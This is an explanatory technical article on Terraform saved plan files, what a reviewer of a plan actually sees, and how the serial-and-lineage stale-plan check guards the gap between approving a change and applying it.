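# Terraform saved plans and stale-plan detection as a model for approving a change and then applying it

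## Plans, state and providers: how Terraform changes infrastructure

Terraform is a command-line program from HashiCorp that creates, changes and deletes computing infrastructure, including servers, networks, firewall rules, DNS records and most other things that vendors let customers control through an API. Users write text files describing the infrastructure they want, rather than the steps to create it. Terraform works out what changes are needed to get there from the existing infrastructure, lists them, and carries them out once somebody approves. The newest release is 1.17.2, dated 11 November 2026, according to the copy of HashiCorp's release notes in Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

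Terraform can also save the list of changes to a file, an option that HashiCorp intends mainly for automated pipelines. A person can then read the list in the morning and a machine can carry it out in the afternoon. As in any system where one party approves an action and another performs it, the question is whether the action performed is still the one that was approved. In Terraform, the answer depends on a few parts that are easiest to explain with a small example.

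### Configuration, providers and state

Suppose a company runs a website on Amazon Web Services. It has a web server, a firewall rule that lets web traffic in, and a DNS record that points the site's name to the server's address. The text files that describe these three things are the *configuration*. Shortened, they look like this:

```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami = "ami-2222"                         # was "ami-1111"
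  # ...
}

resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "https" {
  # ...
}

resource "aws_route53_record" "www" {
  records = [aws_instance.web.public_ip]
  # ...
}
```

Each block declares a *resource*, which is one or more infrastructure objects that Terraform manages. The `ami` line names the disk image the server starts from, and an engineer has just changed it to a newer one. The DNS record takes its value from the server's address, so Terraform must handle the server before the record.

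The code for managing Amazon's servers is in a *provider*, a plugin separate from Terraform's core that translates between Terraform's resources and one vendor's API. HashiCorp's *Providers* explains that every resource type comes from a provider, and that providers have their own version numbers and release dates. A team that wants the same configuration to behave the same way next month therefore pins the provider versions in a lock file.

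Terraform uses the *state*, its stored record of the objects it manages, to track which real server the block named `web` stands for. The configuration doesn't contain this information. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes had no state and tagged the real objects instead, which failed because many objects cannot carry tags. The state links each resource to the identifier of one real object and holds a copy of that object's attributes as Terraform last read them. It also records the dependencies between resources, which Terraform needs to delete objects in the right order after someone removes their blocks from the configuration. Each stored version of the state has a number, the *serial*, which increases as new versions replace old ones. The website's state is at serial 41.

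By default the state is a JSON file called `terraform.tfstate` on the user's own disk, as HashiCorp's *State* describes. Teams usually need a shared copy, and the setting for that is the *backend*, the place where Terraform stores the state, such as a cloud storage bucket. Backends differ in a way that matters for approval. According to HashiCorp's *Backend block configuration overview*, some only store the file, while others can also lock it during an operation so that two people cannot run Terraform on it at once. One configuration can serve several separate states, for instance one for testing and one for production, and each of these is a *workspace*. (In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, the word covers more: HashiCorp's *Terraform glossary* includes the configuration, the variables and the history of past runs.)

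### How Terraform computes a plan

A *plan* is the set of changes that Terraform proposes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* lists three steps in order, in which Terraform reads the real objects, compares, and proposes changes. The first step is called the *refresh*. For every object in the state, Terraform queries the provider for the real object's current settings and updates its information to match. For the website, this takes three lookups and a moment.

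Refreshing is slow on large systems. Each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds, and cloud vendors limit how many a customer may make. HashiCorp reports that larger users often turn the refresh off with `-refresh=false`, so that Terraform relies on its stored attributes, but it warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or wrong. The release candidates for version 1.17.0, in October 2026, added a compromise, `-minimal-refresh`, which refreshes only the resources with proposed changes. An approver has reason to care which option the plan's author used, because two lists of changes can look the same even if one is based on a reading from a minute ago and the other on attributes stored last month.

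After reading the real objects, Terraform works out what to do with each resource. HashiCorp's *planning behaviors*, a document for Terraform's developers from version 1.4.7, gives the default rules. Terraform proposes to create an object for any resource block that has no matching object in the state, and to delete any object that has no matching block. If both exist but differ, it proposes an update. It then checks the update with the provider. If the vendor cannot change one of the attributes on an existing object, Terraform turns the update into a replacement, which consists of a delete and a create.

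This is what happens to the web server. Amazon cannot swap the disk image under an existing machine, so the engineer's one-line edit produces the following plan:

| Resource | In the state at serial 41 | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Image `ami-1111`, address 203.0.113.10 | Replace with a new server from `ami-2222` |
| Firewall rule | Lets web traffic in | None |
| DNS record | Points to 203.0.113.10 | Update to the new server's address |

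Terraform would summarize this as one to add, one to change and one to destroy, because a replacement counts as both an addition and a destruction. Amazon hasn't assigned the new server's address yet, so the plan shows it as "known after apply". By default, Terraform destroys the old object before it creates the new one, and until the DNS update goes through, visitors to the site reach an address where no server responds. The `create_before_destroy` setting makes Terraform create the new object first.

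*Applying* a plan means carrying it out. Terraform plans from the configuration, but it builds the list of tasks for an apply from the changes in the plan, according to HashiCorp's architecture notes for version 1.2.3. It sorts the tasks by dependency, runs up to ten at a time by default where dependencies allow, and writes the outcome to the state, which then moves past serial 41. HashiCorp's design rule is that any action with effects outside Terraform should go through a plan and then an apply. HashiCorp acknowledges that some older commands break this rule, and most of them offer no preview.

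### Three ways to apply

The usual way to apply a change is to run `terraform apply` with no arguments. In HashiCorp's source code for version 1.13.3, a single process then locks the state, computes a plan, prints it and prompts the user with "Do you want to perform these actions?" Any answer other than the full word "yes" cancels the operation. After a "yes", the process passes the same plan to the apply step without recomputing it, so the apply step uses the plan the user approved. If the user has turned off all prompts with `-input=false`, Terraform treats the answer as no and stops, according to HashiCorp's manual page *terraform apply command* as it stood in August 2026, when versions 1.15 and 1.16 were current.

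With `-auto-approve`, Terraform still computes and prints a plan, but it starts applying the plan without waiting for approval. At most, somebody has approved the configuration. HashiCorp advises people who use the flag to make sure that nobody can change the infrastructure by other means and, in automated settings, to run a plan and review it first. However, `terraform apply -auto-approve` then computes a new plan, and nothing compares it with the one that was reviewed. HashiCorp calls a plan that Terraform has not saved to a file *speculative*, and warns that other changes made in the meantime can give the final change a different effect from the one the speculative plan showed.

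The remaining way is to save the plan and apply the file:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Between these two commands, a colleague can read the plan, a script can check it against company rules, or hours can pass. `terraform apply tfplan` then applies the plan without asking for confirmation. In the 1.13.3 code, the branch that handles a saved plan has no prompt. It rejects a plan whose computation ended in an error, and otherwise prints the changes and starts applying them. Adding `-auto-approve` makes no difference because, in HashiCorp's words, Terraform "interprets the act of passing the plan file as the approval", even for deletions. The user also cannot change the planning options at this point, since the file already contains the decisions those options would have affected.

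HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* can mislead readers about whether Terraform asks for confirmation before applying a saved plan. The tutorial, whose sample plan comes from version 1.12.0, correctly notes that Terraform does not prompt in this case. Near the end, though, it applies a saved plan that destroys everything, and the printed output includes the question "Do you really want to destroy all resources?" In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform asks that question only when it has computed the plan in the same run, so an engineer who runs `terraform apply tfplan-destroy` expecting a chance to cancel would not get one.

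Passing a saved plan file to `terraform apply` is the only approval the command-line program requires, whether a person, a script or a build server runs the command. The command has no option for an approver's name or signature. An organisation that wants a human to read the plan first has to arrange that outside the command-line program. HCP Terraform can handle part of this. It always works from a saved plan, which it can either apply automatically or hold for a user's approval. HashiCorp notes that a user with only "read" permission cannot give that approval.

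### What HashiCorp promises

Terraform does not prompt for confirmation when a user applies a saved plan, but HashiCorp promises that "Terraform will only perform the changes listed in the plan", even if a pipeline runs on several machines at different times. HashiCorp says it uses saved plans throughout its hosted service for the same reason, because the configuration or the variables may change after the plan and users should not get changes that they never saw. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* makes the strongest claim, presenting the saved plan as a way to perform "an exact set of pre-approved changes" even if the configuration or the real infrastructure has changed in the minutes since.

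This guarantee covers only the actions Terraform takes, not their results. Suppose that, after the engineer saves the website's plan, an administrator copies a customer's files onto the old server. Terraform would still meet the guarantee by replacing the server and repointing the DNS record as planned, but doing so would destroy the files. HashiCorp recommends the saved plan as a convenience because it works "even if" the infrastructure has changed, but a security engineer would consider that a hazard.

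### The gap between checking and acting

The *time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap* is a known security weakness, listed as *CWE-367* in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. A program checks the state of something before using it, but that state can change in between, making the result of the check out of date. In one of MITRE's examples, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. An attacker who replaces the file with a link to another file between these two steps can make the program write to a file the user has no permission to change. The gap can also cause damage without an attacker. In October 2025, a race condition of this kind in the software that manages DNS records at Amazon Web Services let outdated plans take effect, which deleted the addresses of a database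 service and caused a major outage.

In Terraform, the check is the refresh plus a person's reading of the plan, and the use is the apply. Say the engineer saves the website's plan at ten in the morning, a colleague approves it at two, and a pipeline applies it at three. The gap between check and use is five hours. Although the colleague approved the plan only an hour before the apply, the saved file still reflects the infrastructure as it was at ten. With `-refresh=false`, the gap starts even earlier, when Terraform last read the objects.

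One of the remedies MITRE recommends is to lock a resource before checking it and keep it locked through the use. Interactive apply comes close to this, because it locks the state before planning and releases the lock when the work is done. `terraform plan -out` holds the lock only while it runs. Terraform could in principle hold it until the apply, but then nobody else could change anything in the website's workspace for five hours, even to make urgent repairs, and few teams would accept that. MITRE also advises keeping the interval between check and use short, though it concedes that this does not cure the problem. A team that reads its plans carefully, or requires two signatures on each, makes that interval longer.

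Even the lock in interactive apply blocks only other Terraform runs, and only if the backend supports locking and nobody has disabled it with `-lock=false`. An administrator can still edit the server by hand in Amazon's web console. Both kinds of change are possible during the five hours when the website's plan is under review. If a colleague applies another change through Terraform, the state's serial rises above 41, and Terraform can detect this when it receives the plan file. An edit in the web console leaves the serial at 41, so checking the serial does not reveal it.

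## Saving and reviewing a plan: what the file holds and what the reviewer sees

At ten in the morning the engineer runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which saves the website's plan to a file. The file stores the list of changes as binary data, so the colleague who approves the change at two reads a text that Terraform generates from it. At three the pipeline applies the file, which contains a good deal more than the text the colleague approved.

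### Inside the plan file

HashiCorp describes the format as opaque and does not intend other software to read it, but the file is an ordinary zip archive that any unzip program can open. In HashiCorp's source code for version 1.4.7, the function that creates the archive writes five parts: the change list, two copies of the state, a copy of the configuration and the provider lock file. For the website they look like this:

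```
tfplan                   the change list
tfstate                  the state after the refresh
tfstate-prev             the state before the refresh
tfconfig/m-/main.tf      a copy of the configuration
tfconfig/modules.json    an index to that copy
.terraform.lock.hcl      the provider versions
```

The two copies of the state differ wherever the refresh found something new. `tfstate-prev` is the state as the last apply left it, converted if necessary to the provider's current data format. `tfstate` is the same state after the providers have read the real objects. If an administrator resized the web server by hand last week, the old size is in `tfstate-prev` and the new one in `tfstate`. With `-refresh=false` the two should be identical, because Terraform has read nothing. A comment in the code explains why the archive includes the state and the configuration at all: they let Terraform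 detect that "the world has changed" since planning and refuse to apply the plan. (In practice "the world" here means Terraform's own state, which for the website was at serial 41.)

HashiCorp's 1.4.7 code saves a complete copy of the configuration's source files, with one directory for each *module*, a package of configuration that other configurations can reuse. The website has only its own top-level module, whose directory is called `m-/` because the module's name is empty. If a configuration used published modules, the archive would also contain a copy of each one, and `modules.json` would record its source and version. If a module's publisher released an altered version at noon, a plan made at ten would still contain the old text.

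The lock file, added later than the other parts, records the provider versions that Terraform checked before planning, so Terraform can make sure the same versions are available for the apply.

### The change list

The entry called `tfplan` (confusingly, also the usual name for the whole file) contains the plan proper. Terraform encodes it with Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format from Google. HashiCorp's code for version 1.13.3 shows the contents field by field. Each resource has a record with its address in the configuration, such as `aws_instance.web`, its provider, an action, and the object's attributes before and after that action. The stored values depend on the action:

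| Action | Values in the file | Symbol in the text | Label in the JSON plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | After | `+` | `create` |
| Update | Before and after | `~` | `update` |
| Delete | Before | `-` | `delete` |
| Delete, then create | Before and after | `-/+` | `delete`, `create` |
| Create, then delete | Before and after | `+/-` | `create`, `delete` |
| Read | Before and after | `<=` | `read` |
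| None | One value for both | No line | `no-op` |

Some records also include a reason for the change. The web server has to be replaced because the provider cannot update it in place. In other cases, the reason might be that a user asked for the replacement.

Other fields apply to the whole plan. They record the value of every ordinary input variable (a named setting that users can supply from outside the configuration), the backend with its settings and workspace, the time of planning, the Terraform version, and whether planning ended in an error. They also record the drift found by the refresh, the results of any checks defined in the configuration, and hashes of function results. The function that reads the file checks the time of planning only for correct format and does not compare it with the current time, so a plan does not expire with age.

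The file also records the planning mode and any addresses the user passed to `-target` or `-replace`. With `-target`, Terraform plans only for the named resources and whatever they depend on. If the engineer had targeted `aws_instance.web`, the plan would have replaced the server but left out the DNS record, because the record depends on the server. Visitors would then go to the old address until somebody noticed. A colleague reviewing that plan would see a single harmless-looking replacement, and would need to know the plan was targeted to spot the problem.

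In the Terraform 1.13.3 code, the plan file has no field for `-refresh=false`, although HashiCorp's manual says the file contains "all of the plan options". The file's two copies of the state match if Terraform skipped the refresh or if it refreshed and found nothing new. When they match, an approver has to look at the command that produced the file to know which happened.

### What the file fixes

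Suppose that at noon the engineer changes the `ami` line again, to `ami-3333`, and saves the configuration. At three the pipeline still builds a server from `ami-2222`, because Terraform reads the configuration from the copy in the archive. The edit has no effect until somebody makes a new plan. The archive needs this copy as well as the change list because Terraform can work out some values only during the apply. One of these is the new address for the DNS record, which Terraform will get from the expression `aws_instance.web.public_ip` in the copied configuration.

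A saved plan also works only with the Terraform version that created it. In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform compares the version in the file with its own and, unless the two are identical, stops with an error that "plan files cannot be transferred between different Terraform versions". Even a patch release triggers this. If the build server upgrades itself from 1.17.1 to 1.17.2 over lunch, it will reject the website's plan at three, and the engineer will have to make a new one and get it approved again. That is annoying, but it prevents a version that may behave differently from interpreting a plan that another version made.

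Input variables have more complicated rules. Imagine that the website's image came from a variable called `image_id`, with the value `ami-2222` when the engineer made the plan, and that somebody supplies `ami-3333` at the apply. Terraform never uses the new value, but in HashiCorp's 1.13.3 code its reaction depends on how the value arrives:

- On the command line, through `-var` or a file named with `-var-file`, a different value is an error. Terraform stops before it changes anything and prints both values. Repeating the planned value is allowed.
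- Through an environment variable, `TF_VAR_image_id`, a different value produces a warning, and the apply goes ahead with `ami-2222`.
- In a variable file that Terraform loads automatically, such as `terraform.tfvars`, a different value produces no message at all. A comment in the code explains that the user has not entered it directly.

These rules are fairly recent. In version 1.10.2, HashiCorp fixed a bug that made automatically loaded files wrongly appear as changed during an apply. Version 1.11 replaced a "misleading error" for environment variables with the warning, according to HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v1.11*.

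In the 1.13.3 code, Terraform collects warnings about variables and prints them after the apply has finished, just before the closing summary. Someone who sets an environment variable to redirect the change from the test system to production therefore learns that it had no effect only after Terraform has changed the test system. From the approver's point of view, this is still the right outcome, because Terraform used the approved value.

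### What the file leaves out

The archive contains no executables, so Terraform and the provider plugins must be present on the machine that runs the apply. The lock file only identifies which plugins are required.

Credentials are also missing from the file if the team supplies them through environment variables. HashiCorp's tutorial recommends this for provider credentials and explains that Terraform does not record environment variables in the plan. A password typed into the configuration or the backend's settings is saved, because the archive contains both. Leaving credentials out helps keep them secret, but it also means that the plan does not specify which account it applies to, and the colleague's approval does not cover the identity Terraform uses to make the changes. If a plan only creates new objects and the build server has the keys for the wrong Amazon account, Terraform will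 create them there unless the configuration restricts which accounts are acceptable.

A configuration can also read local files through functions. For example, the web server might get a start-up script from `file("setup.sh")`. The copy of the configuration includes the call to `file` but not `setup.sh`. The archive contains the script's text only as the planned value of the attribute that uses it, and the machine that runs the apply needs the script at the same path.

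The plan file deliberately omits ephemeral values, such as short-lived credentials. HashiCorp's *Terraform 1.10 improves handling secrets in state with ephemeral values* introduced them as values that Terraform stores in neither the plan nor the state. For an ephemeral variable, the file records only that the variable had a value during planning, and the user has to supply one again for the apply.

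### The plan as the colleague reads it

To read a saved plan, the colleague runs `terraform show tfplan`. In HashiCorp's code for version 1.12.2, the command reads the plan, state and configuration from the archive, then gets descriptions of the resource types from the providers so that it can lay out the attributes. A reviewer therefore needs the providers installed. The Terraform versions must match exactly for `show` too, because it must read the same change list. An engineer on 1.17.2 and a colleague on 1.17.1 cannot both open the same file.

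Shortened a little, the text for the website reads:

```
Resource actions are indicated with the following symbols:
  ~ update in-place
-/+ destroy and then create replacement

Terraform will perform the following actions:

  # aws_instance.web must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
      ~ ami       = "ami-1111" -> "ami-2222" # forces replacement
      ~ id        = "i-0a1b2c" -> (known after apply)
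      ~ public_ip = "203.0.113.10" -> (known after apply)
        # (9 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_route53_record.www will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_route53_record" "www" {
        name    = "www.example.com"
      ~ records = [
          - "203.0.113.10",
        ] -> (known after apply)
        # (4 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
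```

The symbol to the left of each resource shows the action, and the same symbols inside a block mark individual attributes. Spacelift's *terraform plan*, a guide from a company that sells a service for running Terraform, describes the terminal colours as green for the plus, yellow for the tilde and red for the minus. The legend at the top lists only the actions that occur in the plan. One plan in HashiCorp's tutorial contains only a replacement, so its legend lists `-/+` but not the tildes on the attributes inside the block.

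This text contains *fixed*, *predicted* and *unknown* information. The fixed parts state exactly what Terraform will do or what value it will request. The predicted parts describe the infrastructure as the refresh found it at ten, or as it is expected to be after the apply, and the actual infrastructure may differ.

| Part of the text | Status |
|---|---|
| Web server "must be replaced", `-/+` | Fixed: Terraform will delete first and create second |
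| `ami`, left of the arrow | Predicted: the image that the old server had at ten |
| `ami`, right of the arrow | Fixed: the image that Terraform will request |
| Server's `id` and `public_ip`, left of the arrow | Predicted: as read at ten |
| Server's `id` and `public_ip`, right of the arrow | Unknown: Amazon assigns both |
| Nine hidden attributes of the server | Fixed in the file, invisible in the text |
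| DNS record "will be updated in-place", `~` | Fixed |
| `records`, left of the arrow | Predicted: as read at ten |
| `records`, right of the arrow | Unknown, although the expression that produces it is fixed |
| No line for the firewall rule | Fixed: Terraform will leave the rule alone. Predicted: the rule still lets traffic in |
| Summary line | Predicted: it counts planned actions, and an apply can fail partway |

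The most important value in the plan, the address to which Terraform will send the site's visitors, is one of the unknown values. The colleague can approve only the rule that produces the address, and the plan's text doesn't show that rule. The text would show the same "known after apply" if the engineer had linked the record to the wrong new server. To check, the colleague has to read the configuration or the JSON version of the plan.

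### What the text hides

Terraform shortens the plan text by leaving out resources without changes and replacing the unchanged attributes of the others with a count. Without this, a plan for a few hundred resources would be unreadable. But the omitted attributes often include the ones that identify an object to a human, so a reviewer reading a long plan may see what forty updates change without being able to tell why. The summary line is of limited help because it gives only counts, so "1 to destroy" could refer to a spare test machine or a customer database.

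When a variable is marked as sensitive, Terraform prints `(sensitive value)` in place of its value. In a HashiCorp tutorial, changing such a variable forces Terraform to replace a resource. The reviewer sees that a secret has changed and that the resource will be destroyed as a result, but sees neither the old secret nor the new one. In *How to show sensitive values*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user with this problem was told to inspect the value through machine-readable output, which the answerer conceded was "not a super convenient answer". If the website's server received its database address through a sensitive variable, a change from the production database to the test one would look the same as a routine password change.

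The file lists all drift, meaning every difference that Terraform found between the state before and after the refresh. It also lists the *relevant attributes*, the sources of the values that contribute to planned changes. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that the second list can be used to filter the first, leaving the outside changes that may have affected the plan. Terraform has applied such a filter to the readable text since version 1.2. If an administrator restarted the web server last week and its address changed, the text includes the change because the DNS record uses the address. If the administrator changed a setting that the configuration leaves open and no other resource uses, the change appears in the file but not in the text. The absence of a drift notice therefore doesn't mean that nobody has touched the infrastructure. Neither list can include anything that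 happens after the refresh.

Each record in the change list also has room for *private data*, which a provider stores for its own later use and which no setting reveals. Releasebot's copy of the 1.16.0 release notes, from August 2026, lists the storage of planned private data as a new feature that lets providers preserve information between plan and apply. Neither the readable text nor HashiCorp's description of the JSON plan has a field for it. The data is unlikely to matter often, but a provider can act on it, and the approver cannot inspect it through either command.

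The readable plan has occasionally been wrong. Until version 1.7.4, in February 2024, Terraform truncated numbers above 2<sup>63</sup> in it, according to HashiCorp's *Releases* (2024). *Releases* also warned users of an early 1.8.0 build that their first plan after upgrading might show updates "with no apparent changes" if they had switched off the refresh, because Terraform had to rewrite part of the state. Few people manage infrastructure with numbers that large, but an update with no visible change is hard to review, and the natural response is to approve it.

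### The JSON plan

`terraform show -json tfplan` prints the plan as JSON, a text format that programs can read. This version omits much less. It includes resources without changes and gives every attribute, and it shows sensitive values in plain text, as HashiCorp's *terraform show command* warns. Separate fields, `before_sensitive` and `after_sensitive`, mark which values a display should hide. For the web server, the core of the record looks like this:

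```
"address": "aws_instance.web",
"change": {
  "actions": ["delete", "create"],
  "before": { "ami": "ami-1111", "public_ip": "203.0.113.10", ... },
  "after":  { "ami": "ami-2222", ... },
  "after_unknown": { "id": true, "public_ip": true, ... }
},
"action_reason": "replace_because_cannot_update"
```

The unknown values are missing from `after` and are marked in `after_unknown`. The JSON plan's `configuration` section also lists the references in each expression, so the colleague could look under `records`, find `aws_instance.web.public_ip`, and see that the DNS record will point to the right server.

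HashiCorp designed the format with automated approval in mind. A replacement appears as two actions so that a script can find every deletion by searching for the word `delete`. A pipeline can check the `applyable` flag to see whether it makes sense to try applying the plan, "possibly after asking a human operator for approval". The `complete` flag is false if reaching the desired result is expected to take at least one more round of planning and applying. A reviewer who approves an incomplete plan is therefore approving only part of the change, because the rest has not been planned yet.

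A team can add its own rules, such as requiring a second signature before anyone deletes a database. HashiCorp sells a policy tool, Sentinel, that tests the planned outcomes in the JSON plan. The release notes for Terraform 1.17.0 list Terraform Policy, which checks plans through a `-policies` option, as generally available. Such rules are most useful on long plans, because a script applies the same checks to every resource, however many there are.

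However, converting the plan to JSON loses information. Lists and sets both become arrays. In `planned_values`, an unknown value and an absent one look the same, so a rule that looks for a forbidden address there will pass a DNS record whose address is not yet known. Script writers have to include a check of `after_unknown` as well, and decide what to do about a value that nobody can check. The description of the format can also lag behind the program. It lists seven valid combinations of actions, but the 1.13.3 code has nine. The two extra ones involve *forgetting* an object, which means Terraform stops managing it but leaves it running. A rule that searches for `delete` would miss a forgotten server.

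Terraform has two kinds of JSON output that are easy to confuse. `terraform show -json`, run on the saved plan file, prints the plan, while `terraform plan -json` prints a running log of events for programs to follow. HashiCorp's *Machine-Readable UI* notes that the log names each resource that has changed outside Terraform but omits the exact changes, which are in the JSON plan. A pipeline that builds its review page from the log therefore gives the reviewer less information than one that uses the JSON plan.

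The notes for the second release candidate of Terraform 1.17.0, dated 14 October 2026, list bug fix 39362: "Read variable values from the plan file when showing a local plan". HashiCorp doesn't say there which versions had the bug or where the values came from before. In the 1.12.2 code, `show` loads the configuration from the archive without giving it any variable values, which works as long as Terraform can load a configuration without them. Version 1.17 also lets users put variables into provider requirements, so the values can now determine which providers a configuration needs. The fix probably has to do with this. In any case, a reviewer on 1.17 should get the values that the engineer planned with, whatever variables are set on the reviewer's own machine.

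With HCP Terraform, the saved file points to a plan stored on a server. The file, called a *bookmark* in the 1.12.2 code, holds the run's identifier and the server's name, which `terraform show` uses to fetch the plan. The service sends a redacted version for the readable text and the full version for `-json`. A colleague who receives the file by email can't see the plan without access to the service.

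### A pasted plan is not the plan

Most reviewers never run `terraform show`. They read the plan as text that a script or the engineer has pasted into a pull request. Replies on HashiCorp's forum also recommend making a text copy. In *Terraform plan Write Out is Not Readable Text*, phillip-burger-sculp asked why the saved file was unreadable. The reply said that only Terraform should read that file, and that the easiest way to get text was to redirect the printed output to a file. In *Reconstruct plan from binary or json*, chell0veck wanted readable evidence to attach to completed jobs, and another reply recommended `terraform show`, which would reproduce "something similar" to the original output.

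Pasted plan text is a copy of Terraform's rendering of the plan, with no checksum or plan number to identify the file it came from. The only link is the file's name, which Terraform prints when it saves the plan, followed by "To perform exactly these actions, run the following command to apply" and the command `terraform apply "tfplan"`. Nearly everyone uses the name `tfplan`, since HashiCorp's manual gives it as the usual convention. In the 1.4.7 code, saving a plan overwrites any existing file with the same name.

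HashiCorp's own tutorial shows how easily the text a reviewer reads can differ from what the plan file holds. It prints the readable text of a saved plan, in which a resource has the old name `more-swan`, and then an excerpt from what should be the JSON version of the same file, in which the old name is `tidy-crawdad`. For an earlier plan, two excerpts that should come from one file give different disk images for the same server. Evidently somebody pasted together output from several runs. The mismatches do no harm in a tutorial, but a reader has to compare the strings one by one to notice them.

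The same thing can happen to the website without any bad intent. The engineer saves the plan at ten and pastes its text into the pull request. At noon the engineer switches to a newer image, `ami-3333`, and runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan` again, which overwrites the old file. At two the colleague reads the text from ten o'clock, sees `ami-2222`, and approves. At three the pipeline applies `tfplan` and builds a server from `ami-3333`. Terraform has correctly performed only the changes in the plan file, but the colleague never saw that plan.

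If the colleague had run `terraform show` on the file itself at two, they would have seen the new image. The file would still have needed protection between two and three to make sure that the pipeline used the same one. Terraform's stale-plan check does not catch this mix-up, because both plans started from the state at serial 41 and the state is still at serial 41 at three.

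## The stale-plan check: comparing serial and lineage

At three o'clock the pipeline runs `terraform apply tfplan`. Before Terraform changes anything, it compares the serial and lineage in the plan file with those of the current state. If both match, the apply goes ahead. If either differs, Terraform stops, and somebody has to make a new plan and get it approved.

### Serial and lineage

One of the labels is the serial, which was 41 when the engineer made the website's plan. The other is the *lineage*, an identifier that Terraform assigns when it first stores a state and copies into every later version. According to HashiCorp's package documentation for version 0.13.7, if two state versions have the same lineage, the one with the higher serial is newer. If their lineages differ, they are unrelated, and comparing their serials is meaningless.

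The serial alone would not be enough. Suppose the company keeps a test copy of the website in a second workspace, and that state is also at serial 41. A plan for the production site would then match the test site's serial. The two states have different lineages, so Terraform can tell them apart.

The plan file's serial and lineage come from the stored version of the state that the plan started from. The refresh may have updated some attributes in the file's copy of the state, but the copy still has serial 41 because planning doesn't store a new version in the backend.

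### The check, step by step

For the website's plan, this is what happens at three o'clock:

1. Terraform locks the state, if the backend supports locking.
2. It fetches the latest version of the state and reads its lineage and serial.
3. It compares the lineage with the one in the plan file. If they differ, it stops with the error "Saved plan does not match the given state".
4. It compares the serials. If the current serial is anything other than 41, it stops with the error "Saved plan is stale".
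5. If both labels match, it applies the plan under the lock from step 1, stores the new state and releases the lock.

The current state's serial must exactly equal the serial recorded in the plan, as HashiCorp engineer apparentlymart explained in April 2023 in the company forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. If the plan recorded serial 41, Terraform would reject it at a current serial of either 40 or 42.

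Terraform has to take the lock before it fetches the state. If it fetched first, a colleague's apply could finish between the two steps, and Terraform would then compare the plan with an outdated state. HashiCorp's tests for this code check that the state is locked after a successful start and unlocked after a failed one.

One of those tests covers stale plans. It stores an empty state with serial 3, creates a plan from an equally empty state with serial 2 and the same lineage, and requires Terraform to reject the plan. The contents are identical and only the number differs, so the check clearly compares labels rather than contents. (The test accepts any error, so it would also pass if Terraform rejected the plan for some other reason.)

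In version 0.15, Terraform correctly rejected stale plans but then failed to unlock the state, which blocked everyone else's work too. In *backend/local: Fix lock when applying stale plan*, alisdair (2021) traced this to clean-up code that checked one variable for errors when the rejection was in another. HashiCorp merged the fix in May 2021.

The full "Saved plan is stale" error reads "the state was changed by another operation after the plan was created". That is usually true, but the check only establishes that two serial numbers differ. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a forum thread from December 2021, a user got this error for a plan that was still being applied. The user had run `terraform show` in a second window to read the plan, and in that version the command also ran the check.

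The message also leaves out what changed, who changed it and the two serials. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another user had left a plan for a couple of days and wanted to know what had happened since. The reply suggested making a new plan and comparing its text with the old one's.

### The lock while a person decides

Both ways of applying an approved plan use the same lock, but they hold it at different times:

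| Stage | Interactive `terraform apply` | `terraform plan -out`, then `terraform apply tfplan` |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Terraform locks the state | Terraform locks the state, then releases it |
| A person reads the plan | Still locked | Not locked |
| Check of serial and lineage | Not needed | Terraform locks the state again, then checks |
| Applying | Still locked | Still locked |
| Finished | Terraform releases the lock | Terraform releases the lock |

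An interactive apply holds the state lock while the user reads the plan, so no other Terraform run that respects the lock can store a new state and make the plan stale. However, an engineer who leaves the approval prompt unanswered blocks the whole workspace for everyone else. The lock records the operation, the time and, where available, the user and machine, which can help colleagues find out who is holding it.

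The saved-plan route replaces the long lock with two short ones and a comparison. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control. Everyone may proceed, and the system rejects any change based on an old version. This suits review well when changes are rare and reviews are slow, but when changes are frequent, people spend their time approving plans that never run.

The second lock matters as much as the comparison. If the backend cannot lock, or the pipeline passes `-lock=false`, two pipelines could both fetch the state at serial 41, pass the check and start applying. HashiCorp requires each backend's code to detect other processes' updates when it saves a state, but by then both pipelines may have changed real servers.

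According to HashiCorp's package documentation, a backend may block processes that ignore the lock but doesn't have to. A script with write access to the storage bucket could therefore replace the state file during an apply.

### Cases for a plan made at serial 41

The result at three depends on what has happened to the state since ten:

| Event between ten and three | State at three | Result |
|---|---|---|
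| None | Serial 41, same lineage | Accepted |
| A colleague applies an unrelated change | Serial 42, same lineage | "Saved plan is stale" |
| A colleague runs an apply that finds nothing to change | Serial 41, same lineage | Accepted |
| Somebody discards the state and builds a new one for the same servers | Any serial, new lineage | "Saved plan does not match the given state" |
| The pipeline applies this same plan early | Serial 42 or higher, same lineage | "Saved plan is stale" |

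An edit in Amazon's web console belongs with the accepted cases, because it leaves the serial alone.

An apply with no changes puzzled kansberry, whose team kept its state in Azure storage. Two workflows that shared one configuration ran at the same time. The first had nothing to change in that configuration, but its apply updated the "Last Modified" time on the state file, and the second workflow's plan then failed as stale. kansberry suspected that Terraform was comparing timestamps, but apparentlymart replied that it compares serial and lineage. kansberry then ran a plan and an apply with no changes, found that the serial and lineage stayed the same, and asked whether that was expected. apparentlymart explained that a backend saves a new version only if the contents are different.

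That still left the original error unexplained, since some operation must have raised the serial. It may have been an apply that reported no changes. A plan proposes no changes if the real objects already match the configuration, but the refresh may still have read a new attribute value, such as a server's changed address. HashiCorp's 1.13.3 code runs the apply step and writes out the resulting state even if there is nothing to do, so the serial can rise if the refreshed attributes differ from the stored ones. For the website, the third row of the table therefore holds only if the colleague's refresh found nothing new.

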